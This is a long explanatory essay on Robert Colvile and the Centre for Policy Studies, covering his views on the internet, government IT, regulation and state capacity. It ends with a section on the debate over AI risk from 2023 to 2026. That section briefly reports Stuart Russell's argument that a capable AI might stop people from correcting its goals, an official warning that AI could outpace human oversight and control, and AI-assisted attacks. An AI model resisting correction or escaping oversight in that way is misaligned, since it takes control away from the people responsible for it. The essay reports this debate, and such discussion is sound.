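# Robert Colvile and the Centre for Policy Studies on AI and reforming the British state

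## Colvile's early work on the internet, speed and government, 2008 to 2016

Robert Colvile is a British journalist and the director of the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a free-market think tank in London. Since 2008 he has written about how digital technology affects politics and government. He spent his early career at the Daily Telegraph, as features editor, leader writer and comment editor, and then became news director of BuzzFeed UK. The author biography on the bookseller Abbey's page for his 2016 book, *The Great Acceleration*, also lists a research fellowship at the CPS. According to *Joining The Sunday Times* and older posts on his website, Colvile became editor of CapX, the CPS's online comment site, in autumn 2016 and director of the CPS in October 2017, and later added a political column in The Sunday Times.

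Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the CPS in 1974 to argue against the post-war consensus on state management of the economy and for free markets, low taxes and a small state. It pressed for the privatisation of British Telecom, which Thatcher's government carried out. The CPS is formally independent of the Conservative Party but close to it, and in a 2019 poll Conservative MPs rated it the most influential think tank. It does not publish a list of its donors, so readers cannot tell whether any of them stands to gain from a given CPS proposal. Transparify, a group that grades think tanks on financial openness, called it "highly opaque" in 2016, and the website Who Funds You? gave it a D in 2023, on a scale from A to E.

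Much of what Colvile and the CPS propose depends on who does what in British central government. The prime minister picks ministers, who are politicians, to head departments such as the Treasury or the Home Office. Civil servants staff those departments and stay when the government changes. "Whitehall" is shorthand for the departments and their officials together. The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2019) covers ministerial departments, executive agencies and non-ministerial departments separately. An executive agency runs a particular service for a department. For example, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency issues driving licences for the Department for Transport. A non-ministerial department, such as the tax authority HM Revenue and Customs, has officials at its head instead of a minister. Government also funds public bodies, or quangos, such as the Environment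 Agency, which ministers do not run from day to day. So the people who decide a policy often work in a different organisation from those who carry it out.

Colvile illustrates the paperwork this produces with a story about a minister in charge of two departments who has to write himself a formal letter asking for a policy change, and then writes back to refuse. The story appears on the World Economic Forum's *Robert Colvile* page, in the teaser for one of his articles.

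### "Politics, Policy and the Internet" (2008)

The CPS published Colvile's first long treatment of the subject in February 2008, when Facebook was four years old and Twitter not yet two. He began by arguing that the internet would gradually but unstoppably change the language and conduct of politics in the twenty-first century, as television and radio had in the twentieth. He then applied the argument first to the parties and then to the state, according to the paper's summary, which the German blog Achgut reproduced.

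Colvile argued that British parties, which used their websites to broadcast, should change from "send" to "receive" and learn from the bloggers and campaigners who already knew how to hold an audience. Montgomerie (2007) had accused the parties of being stuck in "send mode" eight months earlier, in *The next general election will be won and lost on the internet*. In *Political elites have failed to adapt to the internet age*, Colvile added two reasons why the medium would force the change. The first was that it made politics more open. Politicians could no longer tell different audiences different things, because anyone could search for their past statements, and a mother in her study could read the same information on schools or hospitals as a minister in Whitehall. The second was that people who did well online sounded like individuals, informed or funny or rude, and the guarded language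 of the broadcast interview would not work there.

In the third of a series of articles for the website ConservativeHome, Colvile (2008) argued that the internet would also make it easier for citizens to organise. Laurie Pycroft, a teenager from Swindon, had founded Pro-Test, a group defending animal research, largely from his bedroom. Customers who organised on Facebook had made the bank HSBC back down over charges. Parents could find one another online to set up the co-operative schools that David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, was proposing. Colvile also argued that MPs could regain influence by dealing with constituents directly, and that access to official data "could revolutionise" policy-making.

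His last and most ambitious claim was that people who get instant answers everywhere else would stop tolerating delay and evasion from government, and so "the individual, and not the state, will be the master in the digital age".

Most of the paper's evidence concerned the parties. Hitwise, a firm that measured web traffic, had compared their sites between June and November 2007. Lilleker (2008), an academic who blogged about the paper, copied its figures, which gave the Conservatives 0.001% of the online market, the Liberal Democrats 0.00043%, the Greens 0.00012% and the far-right British National Party (BNP) 0.0022%. Labour is listed twice, at 0.00018% and 0.00051%, so one of those figures presumably belongs to another party. The shares other than the BNP's add up to about 0.0022%, which supports Colvile's most quoted finding, that the BNP's site had as large a share as the other parties'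 sites combined. Even the BNP's share was only roughly one visit in 45,000.

Colvile reported that, for most of the period he looked at, Britons searched Google for Gordon Brown less often than for Chantelle, the winner of Celebrity Big Brother in 2006. But they searched for "council tax" more than "Gordon Brown", "NHS" more than "Parliament", and "exam results" more than "Prime Minister's Questions". He concluded that people who have no interest in politics are still interested in what it can do for them. He also acknowledged that many people were not online. Only 61% of households had internet access, and 71% of people aged 65 and over had never been online, down from 82% a year earlier.

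Two objections came quickly. In its *Politics, policy and the internet* (2008) post, the blog EU Referendum pointed out that the BNP had the most popular party site and that the site was hardly interactive. If so, the traffic figures could not show that parties attract visitors by being in "receive" mode; the bloggers thought the BNP succeeded by being informative. Colvile argued that the BNP led because the mainstream parties had wasted their chance, which explains why their traffic was low but not why the BNP's was high. A simpler explanation is that people look online for parties they seldom see on television. The second objection came from Lilleker, who doubted whether web hits translated into votes. The BNP won no seats at the 2010 general election.

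The final step is also weak because impatience alone does not move power from the state to the individual. A tired newspaper reader can go to another site, but a taxpayer has only one tax authority. Digital technology can also shift power towards the state. In 2009 Sam Talbot Rice, speaking for the CPS at a seminar that Modern Liberty transcribed, warned that "transformational government", the Labour government's programme for rebuilding services around technology, could change the citizen's relationship with the state, and that it would be "transformation for the worse". In those years the CPS's worry about how a digital state might affect people was at least as strong as its hope that citizens would use technology to change the state.

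### The Great Acceleration (2016)

Eight years later, in *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile widened the subject from politics to the pace of life in general. The book examines speed in brains and bodies, relationships, the media, financial markets, politics and the natural world. His evidence that life has become faster includes a study of walking pace and similar measures in about 30 cities, which researchers from California State University conducted in the early 1990s. When the British Council repeated the study about fifteen years later, the pace had risen.

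Technology is the obvious driver of acceleration, and Colvile thought people wanted the speed it brought. In an article for the International Business Times, he argued that the forces of acceleration are strong because "they're what we've actually chosen": people like novelty, information and stimulation. Phones deliver a steady supply of small rewards, and he cited a 2003 experiment in which only three of 220 students managed to go without theirs for 72 hours. In *How the World is Getting Faster, Faster*, the interviewer on the podcast jeffs2009 (2016) also named growing cities, global competition and the demand for productivity at work as pressures.

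Colvile judged the result mostly good because faster places tend to have better health, more innovation and more prosperity. He also argued that earlier generations had panicked about the telegraph, the railway and the bicycle, which was said to give women bulging eyes, but adopted all three because they made life better. The first reason is a correlation, and cities may be fast because they are rich. The second is firmer, though the fact that people wanted these inventions doesn't quite show that they benefited from them. Colvile acknowledged that speed also brought stress, lost sleep, depression among the young and what he called "extraordinary turbulence". He wanted people to learn when to go fast and when to go slow.

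The turbulence reaches politicians mainly through the news. In *Fast and furious*, his review for The Spectator, Steven Poole (2016) reported Colvile's view that round-the-clock media push politicians into wasting time on gossip and soundbites, while online petitions may improve democracy. Tony Blair had similarly complained that the shorter news cycle left almost no time for political thought, according to LSE's *The Village Cycle*. Colvile returned to the press in a talk at the London School of Economics in November 2016, which Russo (2016) wrote up. He said that stories travelled faster, failing business models had cut the number of reporters, and those who remained were tempted to chase a popular story before checking it, so false news spread as easily as true. "We don't have to race to destruction if we don't want to," he said. He recommended regulation for both politics and finance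 rather than an abrupt slowdown.

Poole called the book "excellently researched and thoughtful" but doubted its central image of a world speeding up. He noted that complaints about the speed of modern life go back to the late nineteenth century, and that Colvile might be extrapolating from one unusual decade, which produced the iPhone, Facebook and Uber. Colvile's own stories about telegraphs and bicycles support Poole's point, since they suggest that every generation feels life is speeding up. Colvile's argument about government holds even if Poole is right, because a department that takes years to deliver a computer system has a problem whether or not the rest of the world is still accelerating.

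Other reviewers were cooler about *The Great Acceleration* (2016). The Kirkus Reviews reviewer thought its argument familiar and its prescriptions fuzzy. Library Journal's reviewer dismissed the book as a "muddled quilt of popular works" and complained that Colvile lamented the pressure on British politicians but forgot what stable government provides, such as good schools and consumer information. The point about stable government is important because some of government's slowness is deliberate, meant to make decisions predictable and give people time to object. A case for faster government has to separate this deliberate delay from waste.

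### Small software teams instead of large contracts

Colvile turned his interest in speed into a practical proposal for government computing. According to Poole, he argued that the state could save a great deal of money on failed IT contracts by using agile in-house teams. Under the traditional contract, officials write down everything a system must do, a supplier spends years building it, and nobody learns whether it works until most of the money has been spent. Whenever officials change their minds along the way, the contract has to be renegotiated. An agile team releases a rough version of one small part within weeks, watches people use it, corrects it and moves on to the next part. The team still makes mistakes, but finds them while they are cheap to fix. If the government employs the developers itself, it also keeps the knowledge of how the system works.

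The government had plenty of recent failures to learn from. It scrapped the £12 billion NHS National Programme for IT in September 2011. The first e-Borders scheme, begun in 2003 to collect data on everyone entering or leaving the country, lasted 11 years and cost £830 million before it was cancelled. It left border staff with largely manual systems.

By 2016 this was a common view. The campaigning charity mySociety (2009) had called for an end to "huge technology contracts" and for officials who understood the internet. Before the 2010 election, the Conservatives promised a small in-house development team. Magee, Stephen and colleagues argued for agile methods in *System Error*, a report for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, when government was spending about £16 billion a year on IT. In the foreword to Policy Exchange's *Smaller Better Faster Stronger*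 (2013), a former Conservative adviser recalled that people had at first told him such ideas were "unworkable".

The Government Digital Service, which the coalition government set up in 2011, was already a working example. According to Clement (2018), in *Book review*, it cut £4 billion from the IT bill within a few years and launched GOV.UK, the single website for public services, and by 2016 Britain had risen from eighth to first in the United Nations index of e-government. Clement was reviewing a manual by four of the people who had done the work, so this is close to the service's own account. Saving £4 billion over several years is real progress, but not an enormous amount next to £16 billion a year.

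The method has limits. The Institute for Government warned that departments depend on decades-old systems that are hard to adapt, that there is little political tolerance for the quick, cheap failures agile work relies on, and that some projects have to be done in order, such as digging tunnels before laying track. A critic in Computer Weekly argued that the Government Digital Service's reforms had themselves become slow, with large teams researching users at length before building anything.

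### Which expectations came true

Colvile was right that outsiders would do best online. UK Election Analysis' *UKIP the web's darling* argued that the anti-EU party UKIP and other small parties were well placed to gain from the web in 2015 because traditional news gave them little space. Reform UK, UKIP's successor on the populist right, drew nearly three times as many social media interactions as Labour at the 2024 general election, according to The Spectator Australia. The move to "receive" was less complete. Gibson (2013), in *Party change, social media and the rise of ‘citizen-initiated’ campaigning*, found that parties began to hand campaign tasks to supporters in 2010, which is some way short of letting them shape policy.

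Colvile was wrong about MPs and the internet, or at least too hopeful. MPs did go online, and PLMR's *Are We Experiencing a Digital Revolution in Politics?* (2013) reports that 71% of them were on Twitter. But Ball, in *Social media has ruined politics*, describes MPs who find almost every platform hostile and can barely reach ordinary voters through any of them. The turbulence Colvile predicted in 2016 arrived within months, with the Brexit referendum and what Shipman (2024), in *Hyper-history*, called an "almost revolutionary cascade of events".

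The results in government are mixed. Official data did open up, and Prospect's *Mash the state* recounts how ministers brought in Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt as information advisers. There is less sign of a revolution in policy-making. In 2008 Colvile took up Cameron's idea that a large enough petition should lead to a debate and a vote in Parliament. This has partly happened, as petitions with 100,000 signatures are now considered for a debate, but no binding vote follows. In-house teams outlasted the coalition that created them, and the Labour government elected in 2024 moved the Government Digital Service into its technology department as the "digital centre of government", in the words of Civil Service World's *CSW Summer 2026 issue* (2026).

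The prediction that the individual would become the master has fared worst. Some dealings with the state became easier, and mySociety's *Written evidence (DAD0051)* credits online voter registration with helping renters and others who move often. But the Institute for Government's *Making a success of digital government* (2016) reports that in October 2016 four in five British adults used the internet every day, while only two-thirds had ever carried out a transaction with government online. People had grown used to speed, much as Colvile expected, but the state had not kept up.

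## Why the British state struggles to deliver: Colvile's diagnosis since 2017

Since taking over the CPS in 2017, Colvile has written less about speed and more about incentives, the rewards and penalties that lead ministers, officials and regulators to act as they do. In his October 2025 CPS essay *The Responsible Society*, he wrote that "you will always find warped incentives at the heart of" the failures of British government. He seldom blames individuals. Most of the people in his examples produce bad results by doing what their jobs reward.

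One example comes from Thatcher's own government, which moved the funding of social care from the national budget to local councils. Councillors then had a reason not to want new care homes, because these attract elderly residents whose care the council would have to pay for. Colvile blames this for a collapse in care home construction, citing a 2019 CPS paper by the Conservative politician Damian Green. Another example is the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Officials reportedly told the parties negotiating the 2010 coalition that it would cost £50 million a year. It now costs £15.5 billion, and no party dares to remove it because people over 55 cast most of the votes in most constituencies.

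### Money and output in the NHS

Colvile made an early version of the argument about the health service. In 2018 the government promised the NHS a real-terms rise of 3.4% a year for five years. Colvile, in *Time for economic reform in the NHS?*, thought most of the public debate was wrongly focused on whether that was enough. The CPS had compared NHS funding with NHS productivity, the amount of care provided for each unit of staff, money and equipment, in every year since 1995, and found that the two tended to move in opposite directions. His explanation was that ministers under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown felt almost no pressure to spend the new money well, while the austerity that followed forced managers to think harder about how they used what they had.

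The CPS estimated that raising the NHS budget by 4% a year for a decade instead of 3% would cost 10% more but improve outcomes by only 5%. Productivity mattered far more. If it grew for ten years as fast as in its best five years since 1995, the NHS would produce 73% more, compared with less than 20% more at the pace of its worst five.

He blamed part of the problem on pay, which takes up about 65% of NHS England's budget. Drawing on a CPS report by the neurologist Paul Goldsmith, he argued that hospitals in poorer areas cannot offer more to attract better staff, and that managers have little scope to reward good work. The one large bonus scheme, worth up to £77,320 a year, was open only to senior doctors and was not tied to their hospital's goals. He also asked why the NHS still used pagers and fax machines when a hospital trust in St Helens had gone paperless and then saved roughly the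 cost of the project every year. He wanted a cross-party Royal Commission on the whole service, since people inside it cannot easily criticise it.

The comparison between funding and productivity is weaker than it looks because, although it covers more than twenty years, most of the contrast comes from one period of generous funding and one of tight funding. Training doctors and building wards takes years, so output should lag behind spending even in a well-run service. A hospital can also treat more patients per pound for a while by putting off repairs. Later events fit Colvile's pattern, however. In *The NHS productivity puzzle*, a report for the Institute for Government, Freedman and Wolf (2023) found that hospitals had more staff than ever after the pandemic, but their activity was still below earlier levels on some measures.

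### Rules whose cost nobody counts

Colvile opens *Red tape* (2024), his article about a CPS report on regulation, with an anonymous minister's list of options: a minister can ban something, require it, tax it, subsidise it or give a speech about it. The Treasury watches taxes and subsidies closely, but nobody watches requirements in the same way. A senior civil servant told the CPS that getting extra money out of the Treasury was agonising, but admitted that officials could impose the same cost on businesses or consumers almost without effort. So a department that has to be seen to act but has no money tends to write a rule.

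Before Parliament passes a new rule, officials have to write an impact assessment estimating the rule's costs and benefits. Colvile argued that the most junior person in the office often fills it in long after the minister has decided. More than one minister who had run a large department told the CPS they had never looked at the assessments when making decisions.

For *The future of regulation* (Colvile and Clougherty, 2024), CPS researchers went through the assessments for more than 3,000 pieces of legislation from 2010 to 2019. They found that new rules in that decade cost business £35 billion a year before counting any benefits. After subtracting the benefits the government claimed, and leaving out pension changes, the figure was £6 billion a year. The Conservatives promised throughout the decade to cut regulation, and they could say they were doing so because their targets exempted the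 Treasury, procurement and everything that came from the European Union. The environment department once counted the charge on plastic bags as deregulation worth £200 million a year, because supermarkets would no longer have to give bags away.

The £6 billion figure comes from the same assessments that Colvile calls unfit for purpose, so it is better evidence that the burden grew than of how much it grew. His individual cases are more persuasive. MiFID II, a large package of EU rules for financial markets, had an official cost of £105.2 million a year, which Colvile thinks is far too low. Whoever filled in the form left off the "million" and reversed the sign, so the government's formal position was that MiFID II would benefit the economy by £105.20 a year, and no one in government corrected the error. (The 2025 essay gives the figure as £115.2 million, with the same mistake.)

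The other case is the rule on second staircases. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the government proposed requiring a second staircase in new residential buildings over 30 metres, then lowered the threshold to 18 metres. Its assessment put the cost at £583,500 per building, mainly for building the stairs. Colvile and Clougherty added the value of the living space lost to the staircase and arrived at £7.3 million. Their estimate of the lost space came from the industry, which has an interest in a high number, but officials had left out the loss entirely, arguing that developers could make the building taller or wider. English planners rarely allow that. Colvile also pointed out that officials could cite no comparable incident in which a second staircase would have helped, though the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence against the rule when the danger is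 a rare catastrophe.

The CPS wants government to treat rules like spending. An independent Regulatory Audit Office would check cost estimates, and a senior minister could veto new rules as the Chancellor can refuse new spending. Departments and quangos would list every rule they already impose. Ministers would have to review each new rule after a set period, and keeping it would require an active decision. These proposals don't specify how much regulation a government should have, and Colvile says the case for counting costs should appeal to people who want more regulation.

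### Legal duties and cautious regulators

In his 2025 essay, Colvile adds a cause that better estimates would not remove. He argues that government is full of trade-offs but that the law treats some aims as absolute, including environmental protection, equality, carbon reduction and safeguarding. He calls these principles "meta-laws" because they shape decisions in every department and can stop ministers from doing things they were elected to do.

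Colvile explained how this works in evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in December 2025 (*Regulators and growth*, 2025). The rules protecting natural habitats require proof beyond reasonable scientific doubt that a project will do no harm, which hardly any project can provide. He said courts have read the rules so strictly that a single extra toilet near a protected site can stop a house from being built, although farm fertiliser does most of the damage to rivers. At Ebbsfleet, a new town in Kent, the conservation body Natural England protected much of the planned town centre and said the courts had forbidden it to consider the effect on growth.

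A disputed estimate can make a cost look absurd. Sam Dumitriu of the campaign group Britain Remade, who gave evidence beside Colvile, said that Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, would spend about £700 million on protecting roughly one small trawler's worth of fish. Lord Teverson, a committee member who had worked on the plant's regulation, replied that a Welsh Government report put the number at risk at 180 million fish a year. There is also a case for making some protections absolute, because a minister can always find a project that seems more urgent than protecting a river. Colvile's argument is strongest where a rule prevents a developer from protecting the same wildlife more cheaply elsewhere.

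Regulators also have their own reasons to be cautious. Colvile told the peers that regulators mainly aim to avoid having to explain a failure to a parliamentary committee, and that "no one ever gets promoted" for approving a company that later does well. Ministers then press for growth without changing regulators' legal duties or giving them enough staff. He still wants independent regulators, and praised the school inspectorate Ofsted and the General Medical Council as necessary. He would make growth a primary duty for regulators generally, to offset their tendency to say no.

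One of Colvile's own stories suggests a danger in that. Before the 2008 crisis, a friend at the financial regulator warned that something was wrong with the mortgage market. Colleagues told him to keep quiet because the message from above was about growth and tax revenue. Colvile told the story to show how regulators respond to political signals, but it also shows that a strong signal for growth can discourage staff from raising concerns.

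Business opinion gives his case some support. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan* (2025) update reported that 47% of firms called regulation an obstacle to success in 2024, up slightly from 45% in 2022. The government also counted more than 100 bodies involved in regulation, and 17 of the main ones employed 36,000 people. Colvile objected to how ministers planned to help. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister from 2024 to 2026, had first promised to cut the cost of complying with regulation by a quarter. The target then covered only administrative costs, such as filling in forms, which Colvile put at about a third of the original ambition. To estimate the savings, officials took the hours that managers guessed in a telephone survey and multiplied them by the number of companies and the average wage, even though most respondents were directors.

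### "Regulating for Growth" and the drone problem

New technologies suffer most from this caution, according to Matthew Feeney, then the CPS's head of technology and innovation. In *Regulating for growth*, Feeney (2024) argued that an overzealous and outdated approach to new technology would lose Britain jobs and undermine the government's ambition to make it a "tech superpower". He gave the example of drones, where existing rules make it harder for farmers to spread fertiliser and for energy companies to inspect offshore wind turbines.

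Colvile explained to the peers why such cases are difficult, drawing on a CPS paper on innovation that he did not name and that may be Feeney's. Some inventions, such as cryptocurrency, are "born free", meaning that nobody has thought of them before, so no rule covers them and the law is changed later. Others are "born captive", because they arrive in a field that already has rules. A drone that waters crops is an aircraft, a farm machine and a source of runoff, and Colvile thought four or five regulators could each claim authority over it. Any of them can block it, but none can fully approve it alone. He said one inventor asked several regulators to pick one of their number to take charge, and they told him to go ahead but said they would sue him if they disliked the result.

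Feeney made three main recommendations:

- Each regulator should publish a "policy charter" that sets out the harms it exists to prevent.
- "Permissionless innovation" should be the default, so that a company may try something new unless a rule forbids it.
- Every law should carry a "best-before date", when Parliament reviews it and then scraps or amends it if it is no longer useful.

The charter is the most practical of these. It would make a regulator admit which risks it cares about most, and Colvile would have the minister approve the list so that the two could share the blame when something went wrong. But a charter for each regulator would not settle which regulator is responsible for the farm drone. Dumitriu's proposal for a single "super regulator", which companies could choose when their product fits nowhere else, comes closer to solving that problem. Permissionless innovation suits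 products whose failures are small and reversible. Colvile accepted that regulation matters more where failure could be catastrophic. He and Baroness Harding, who has campaigned for child safety online, still disagreed about how much online harm to tolerate. Best-before dates would take up a lot of parliamentary time, and a busy Parliament might renew everything without reading it.

Colvile cited Idaho as evidence that deregulation is safe. The state abolished its whole regulatory code in 2019 and 2020 and brought back only what it considered essential. He had not seen many reports of deaths or food poisoning there, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a study would be.

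### The 2019 manifesto and the Conservative record

Colvile had a chance to put some of this into a party's programme when he co-wrote the Conservative manifesto for the 2019 election, which Boris Johnson won with a large majority. He told the peers that a reader could guess which department had written each part of the technology policy. The Cabinet Office promised to make it easier to get a driving licence online, the culture department promised lots of start-ups, and the Home Office promised, in effect, that nothing bad would ever happen on the internet. Of the promises he mentioned, only the one about driving licences concerned the running of government.

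The manifesto also adopted a CPS idea for mortgages with an interest rate fixed for 25 years. The CPS argued that lenders need not test whether borrowers could afford a higher rate, since the payments on such a loan cannot rise. The Bank of England refused to change the test because its legal duty was financial stability, not home ownership. Colvile presents this as a government unable to carry out its own flagship policy. But Parliament had given the Bank that duty, and the government could have asked Parliament to change it.

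In a 2025 essay, Colvile wrote that the Conservatives "failed to make the country better" and also failed to make it more conservative. Between 2010 and 2024 taxes rose from 32% to 36% of national income. The waiting list for planned NHS treatment grew from 2.6 million to 4.5 million before the pandemic, and later passed 7.7 million. He acknowledged the effects of the financial crisis, Brexit, the war in Ukraine and above all the pandemic, but thought the deeper problem was that these governments never decided what they were for. Each prime minister promised to be the opposite of the last. He thinks Whitehall works best when officials know instinctively what the leader wants and expect "bad things" if they fail to deliver it. The essay does not discuss the 2019 manifesto, although parties normally set out their purpose in a manifesto.

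### The Institute for Government's explanation

The Institute for Government puts more weight on how Whitehall manages its staff and on weakness at the centre, meaning the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office. Its *Whitehall Monitor 2026* examined the civil service in 2025, a year after Starmer had asked its new head, Chris Wormald, for the "complete rewiring of the British state". The report concluded that narrow reforms had never become a coherent programme, that old workforce problems had continued, and that nobody had a clear plan for dealing with their causes. In *Danny Kruger will only fix the centre of government*, Keenan and Thomas responded to the plans of Kruger, who leads Reform UK's preparations for government. They welcomed many of his proposals but argued that the centre is weak and incoherent and that he had misunderstood where power lies.

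Colvile and the Institute for Government agree on a good deal. Colvile complained that Starmer's government had no governing idea, and the institute complained that it had not properly defined the state it wanted to build. Colvile also described how reform plans start strongly at the centre and turn into a "laundry list" once departments push back, which is close to what the institute means by a weak centre.

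They also agree that the civil service has grown, and Colvile cites the institute's own figures. He puts the total at 551,000 staff, after sharp cuts under the coalition minister Francis Maude. Wilson, in *Starmer promised to ‘rewire the state’*, gives 520,440 for September 2025, the highest in 20 years. The totals probably differ because Wilson counts part-time staff as fractions of a full-time post and Colvile counts people. Colvile says the number has been climbing "vertiginously", but by Wilson's figures it rose by only 4,000 that year, or less than 1%.

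Colvile and the institute disagree about what the growth in headcount means and what to do first. Colvile sees it as a symptom of the laws and incentives that create the work. He argues that cutting staff without changing these is like trimming a hedge, because the numbers will grow back. The institute's diagnosis implies that ministers should first fix how the civil service recruits, manages and keeps people. It isn't possible to tell from headcount alone which of them is right.

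The Ebbsfleet case supports Colvile's diagnosis, because even excellent managers at Natural England could not have weighed up growth if the courts had forbidden it. So does a drug trial that Martin Landray ran through the NHS during the pandemic, for a tenth of the usual cost according to Colvile, although an emergency also gives everyone a clear priority. The mistakes over MiFID II and second staircases are evidence against it, because no law made officials leave out the floor space or misplace a minus sign. A department that gives important estimates to its most junior person and never checks them is badly managed, whatever incentives its minister has.

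The Building Safety Regulator, which approves tall buildings, would be a good test of the two explanations. Lord Best asked whether it was slow only because it had too few staff. Colvile replied that staffing was only part of the problem, and that the regulator treated every application as if it were the first. If more staff clear the backlog under the same rules, the institute's explanation looks better than Colvile's.

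Governments have since tried parts of both approaches. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026) lists a new planning law to speed up major projects, growth goals for regulators and performance reviews led by ministers. In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister with a plan to strengthen the centre against the Treasury and open a "No. 10 North". In *This is how we restore public confidence in government*, Jenkin (2026), a Conservative, called the northern office a gimmick. He also listed a bigger centre among the remedies that earlier governments had tried without success.

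### Cuts and consultants

Both accounts leave room for the simpler explanation that the Conservatives weakened the state. In BBC News' *Starmer and Dominic Cummings now agree on one thing*, a senior government source accepted much of the criticism of Whitehall by Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, but blamed him and his party for "14 years of low pay, bad leadership and demoralisation". The New Statesman (2026) described how outsourcing makes this worse. An ambitious graduate can join the civil service and pay consultants from McKinsey to do the interesting work, or join McKinsey and do it herself for a much higher salary. As more people choose McKinsey, departments have fewer officials who can do the work or judge how well consultants do it, so they hire more consultants.

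Colvile came closest to answering the criticism of cuts in the 2018 article, where he argued that austerity had made the NHS use its money better, while admitting that cracks were beginning to show. His argument covers treatments per pound over a few years, but not the worry about expertise, which takes longer to lose and much longer to rebuild. He has since conceded part of the point about resources, telling the peers that the food regulator lacked the means to make Britain a leader in novel foods after Brexit, as ministers wanted. He would also let public employees swap some of their future pension for higher pay now, which might help departments compete for graduates.

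These writings contain no reply to the objection about consultants. Colvile accepted it for computing when he argued earlier for in-house software teams, but he does not extend it to the rest of Whitehall.

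## AI risk, regulation and use in public services, 2023 to 2026

The CPS published *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Feeney, 2023) in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release and about three weeks before Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper challenged widely cited fears about AI and sought rules that would keep its use safe and reassure the public without stifling innovation. In its announcement of the paper, the CPS conceded that "sci-fi narratives about the destructive potential of AI" were popular but called them "overblown" (listed on Policy Commons as Coupland, 2023, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). It presented the summit as a chance for Britain to lead on regulation and show that it was open to the companies building the next generation of AI.

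Feeney recommended "permissionless innovation" in 2024. That approach suits AI only if people can correct its failures afterwards, so the case for light rules on the most powerful systems depends heavily on whether the destructive scenarios really are overblown.

Many people agreed with the CPS at the time. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the website ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) complained that the summit had dropped real-world concerns for a debate about utopia or annihilation. A House of Lords committee took a milder version of this view a few months later. According to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), the committee wanted ministers to pay more attention to the opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. It also worried that a few technology firms could come to control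 the market. These criticisms are mainly about priorities, and they can hold even if the extreme risks are real, provided those risks are remote enough.

The opposing case came partly from inside government. In *Mind games* (The Spectator, 2023), a former Downing Street adviser recalled AI researchers who believed they were much closer to superintelligent systems than the public knew. Some were frightened because their systems were already doing things they could not understand or predict. The adviser suggested kill switches and caps on computing power. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, described the rival camps at Bletchley. He discussed, among others, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long argued that a machine more capable than people would have reason to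 stop them from correcting its goal if its designers had specified that goal slightly wrongly. A critic who calls this science fiction would still have to show that such machines are far off or that engineers will know how to control them.

The adviser's remedies would also have applied to the few companies that train the largest models. They would hardly have affected a hospital buying a tool to write up appointments, so someone could want strict controls on frontier AI and still share the CPS's enthusiasm for new technology almost everywhere else.

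### The warning of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The institute wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

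In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for international agreement on four points. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept away from bad actors. Burnham plans to pursue this agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

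Andrew Orlowski remains unconvinced. In spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), he wrote that Burnham wants to save the world from a killer AI that doesn't exist. He compared talk of a "tipping point" to climate campaigning, in which he thinks activists use emergencies to get policies into law without proper scrutiny. He has a point about scrutiny, since frightened governments do pass bad laws. But his 2023 complaint that officials feared a technology that might never exist is weaker now that companies have begun using AI to build its own successors.

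The CPS's judgement looks much weaker than it did in 2023. The government's technical experts now treat loss of control as a serious possibility, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing it as a popular story. No AI catastrophe has happened, however, and the institute's uncertainty means the worst scenarios may still prove exaggerated. The contrast between fantastic future risks and practical present ones no longer holds. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

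The CPS was right that the summit gave Britain a chance to lead, though Britain took it mainly through safety work. The institute grew out of the taskforce that Sunak set up in 2023, and in Byrne's transcript Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credits Sunak for it and calls it "a global asset". His four points also leave companies a good deal of freedom. They would require developers to be open and let experts check their work, which is lighter than requiring permission before they build anything.

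### From regulating AI to using it

Feeney's paper isn't a statement of Colvile's own view of AI, and Colvile's proposals for reforming the state, described in the previous sections, include no specific role for AI or estimate of what it would save. Others on the right have been more direct. A contributor to The Spectator's *AI is coming for the lanyard class* (2026) objected to London mayor Sadiq Khan's wish for officials to control AI, arguing that "we need AI to cut bureaucracy".

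Two decades of online government left the departments, agencies and councils looking much as they had at the turn of the century, while the civil service kept growing, according to commentary in the Law Gazette. Having the technology also led officials to ask people for more. The tax authority's "Making Tax Digital" programme, for example, requires self-employed people to file returns four times a year. The think tank Reform, which has no connection with the party Reform UK, once argued for automating much public sector work, and ITPro reported its forecast in *Public sector automation 'would kill off 250,000 jobs'*. By late 2025 the civil service, which is only part of the public sector, was 35% larger than at its low point in 2016, according to the Institute for Government.

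Colvile's complaint that nobody counts the cost of new rules was not about AI, but a similar problem could arise with it. If a department can draft a consultation or a 40-page form in minutes, it may produce more of both, and people will spend more time reading them or filling them in. AI would cut bureaucracy only if somebody also decided which documents the state no longer needs.

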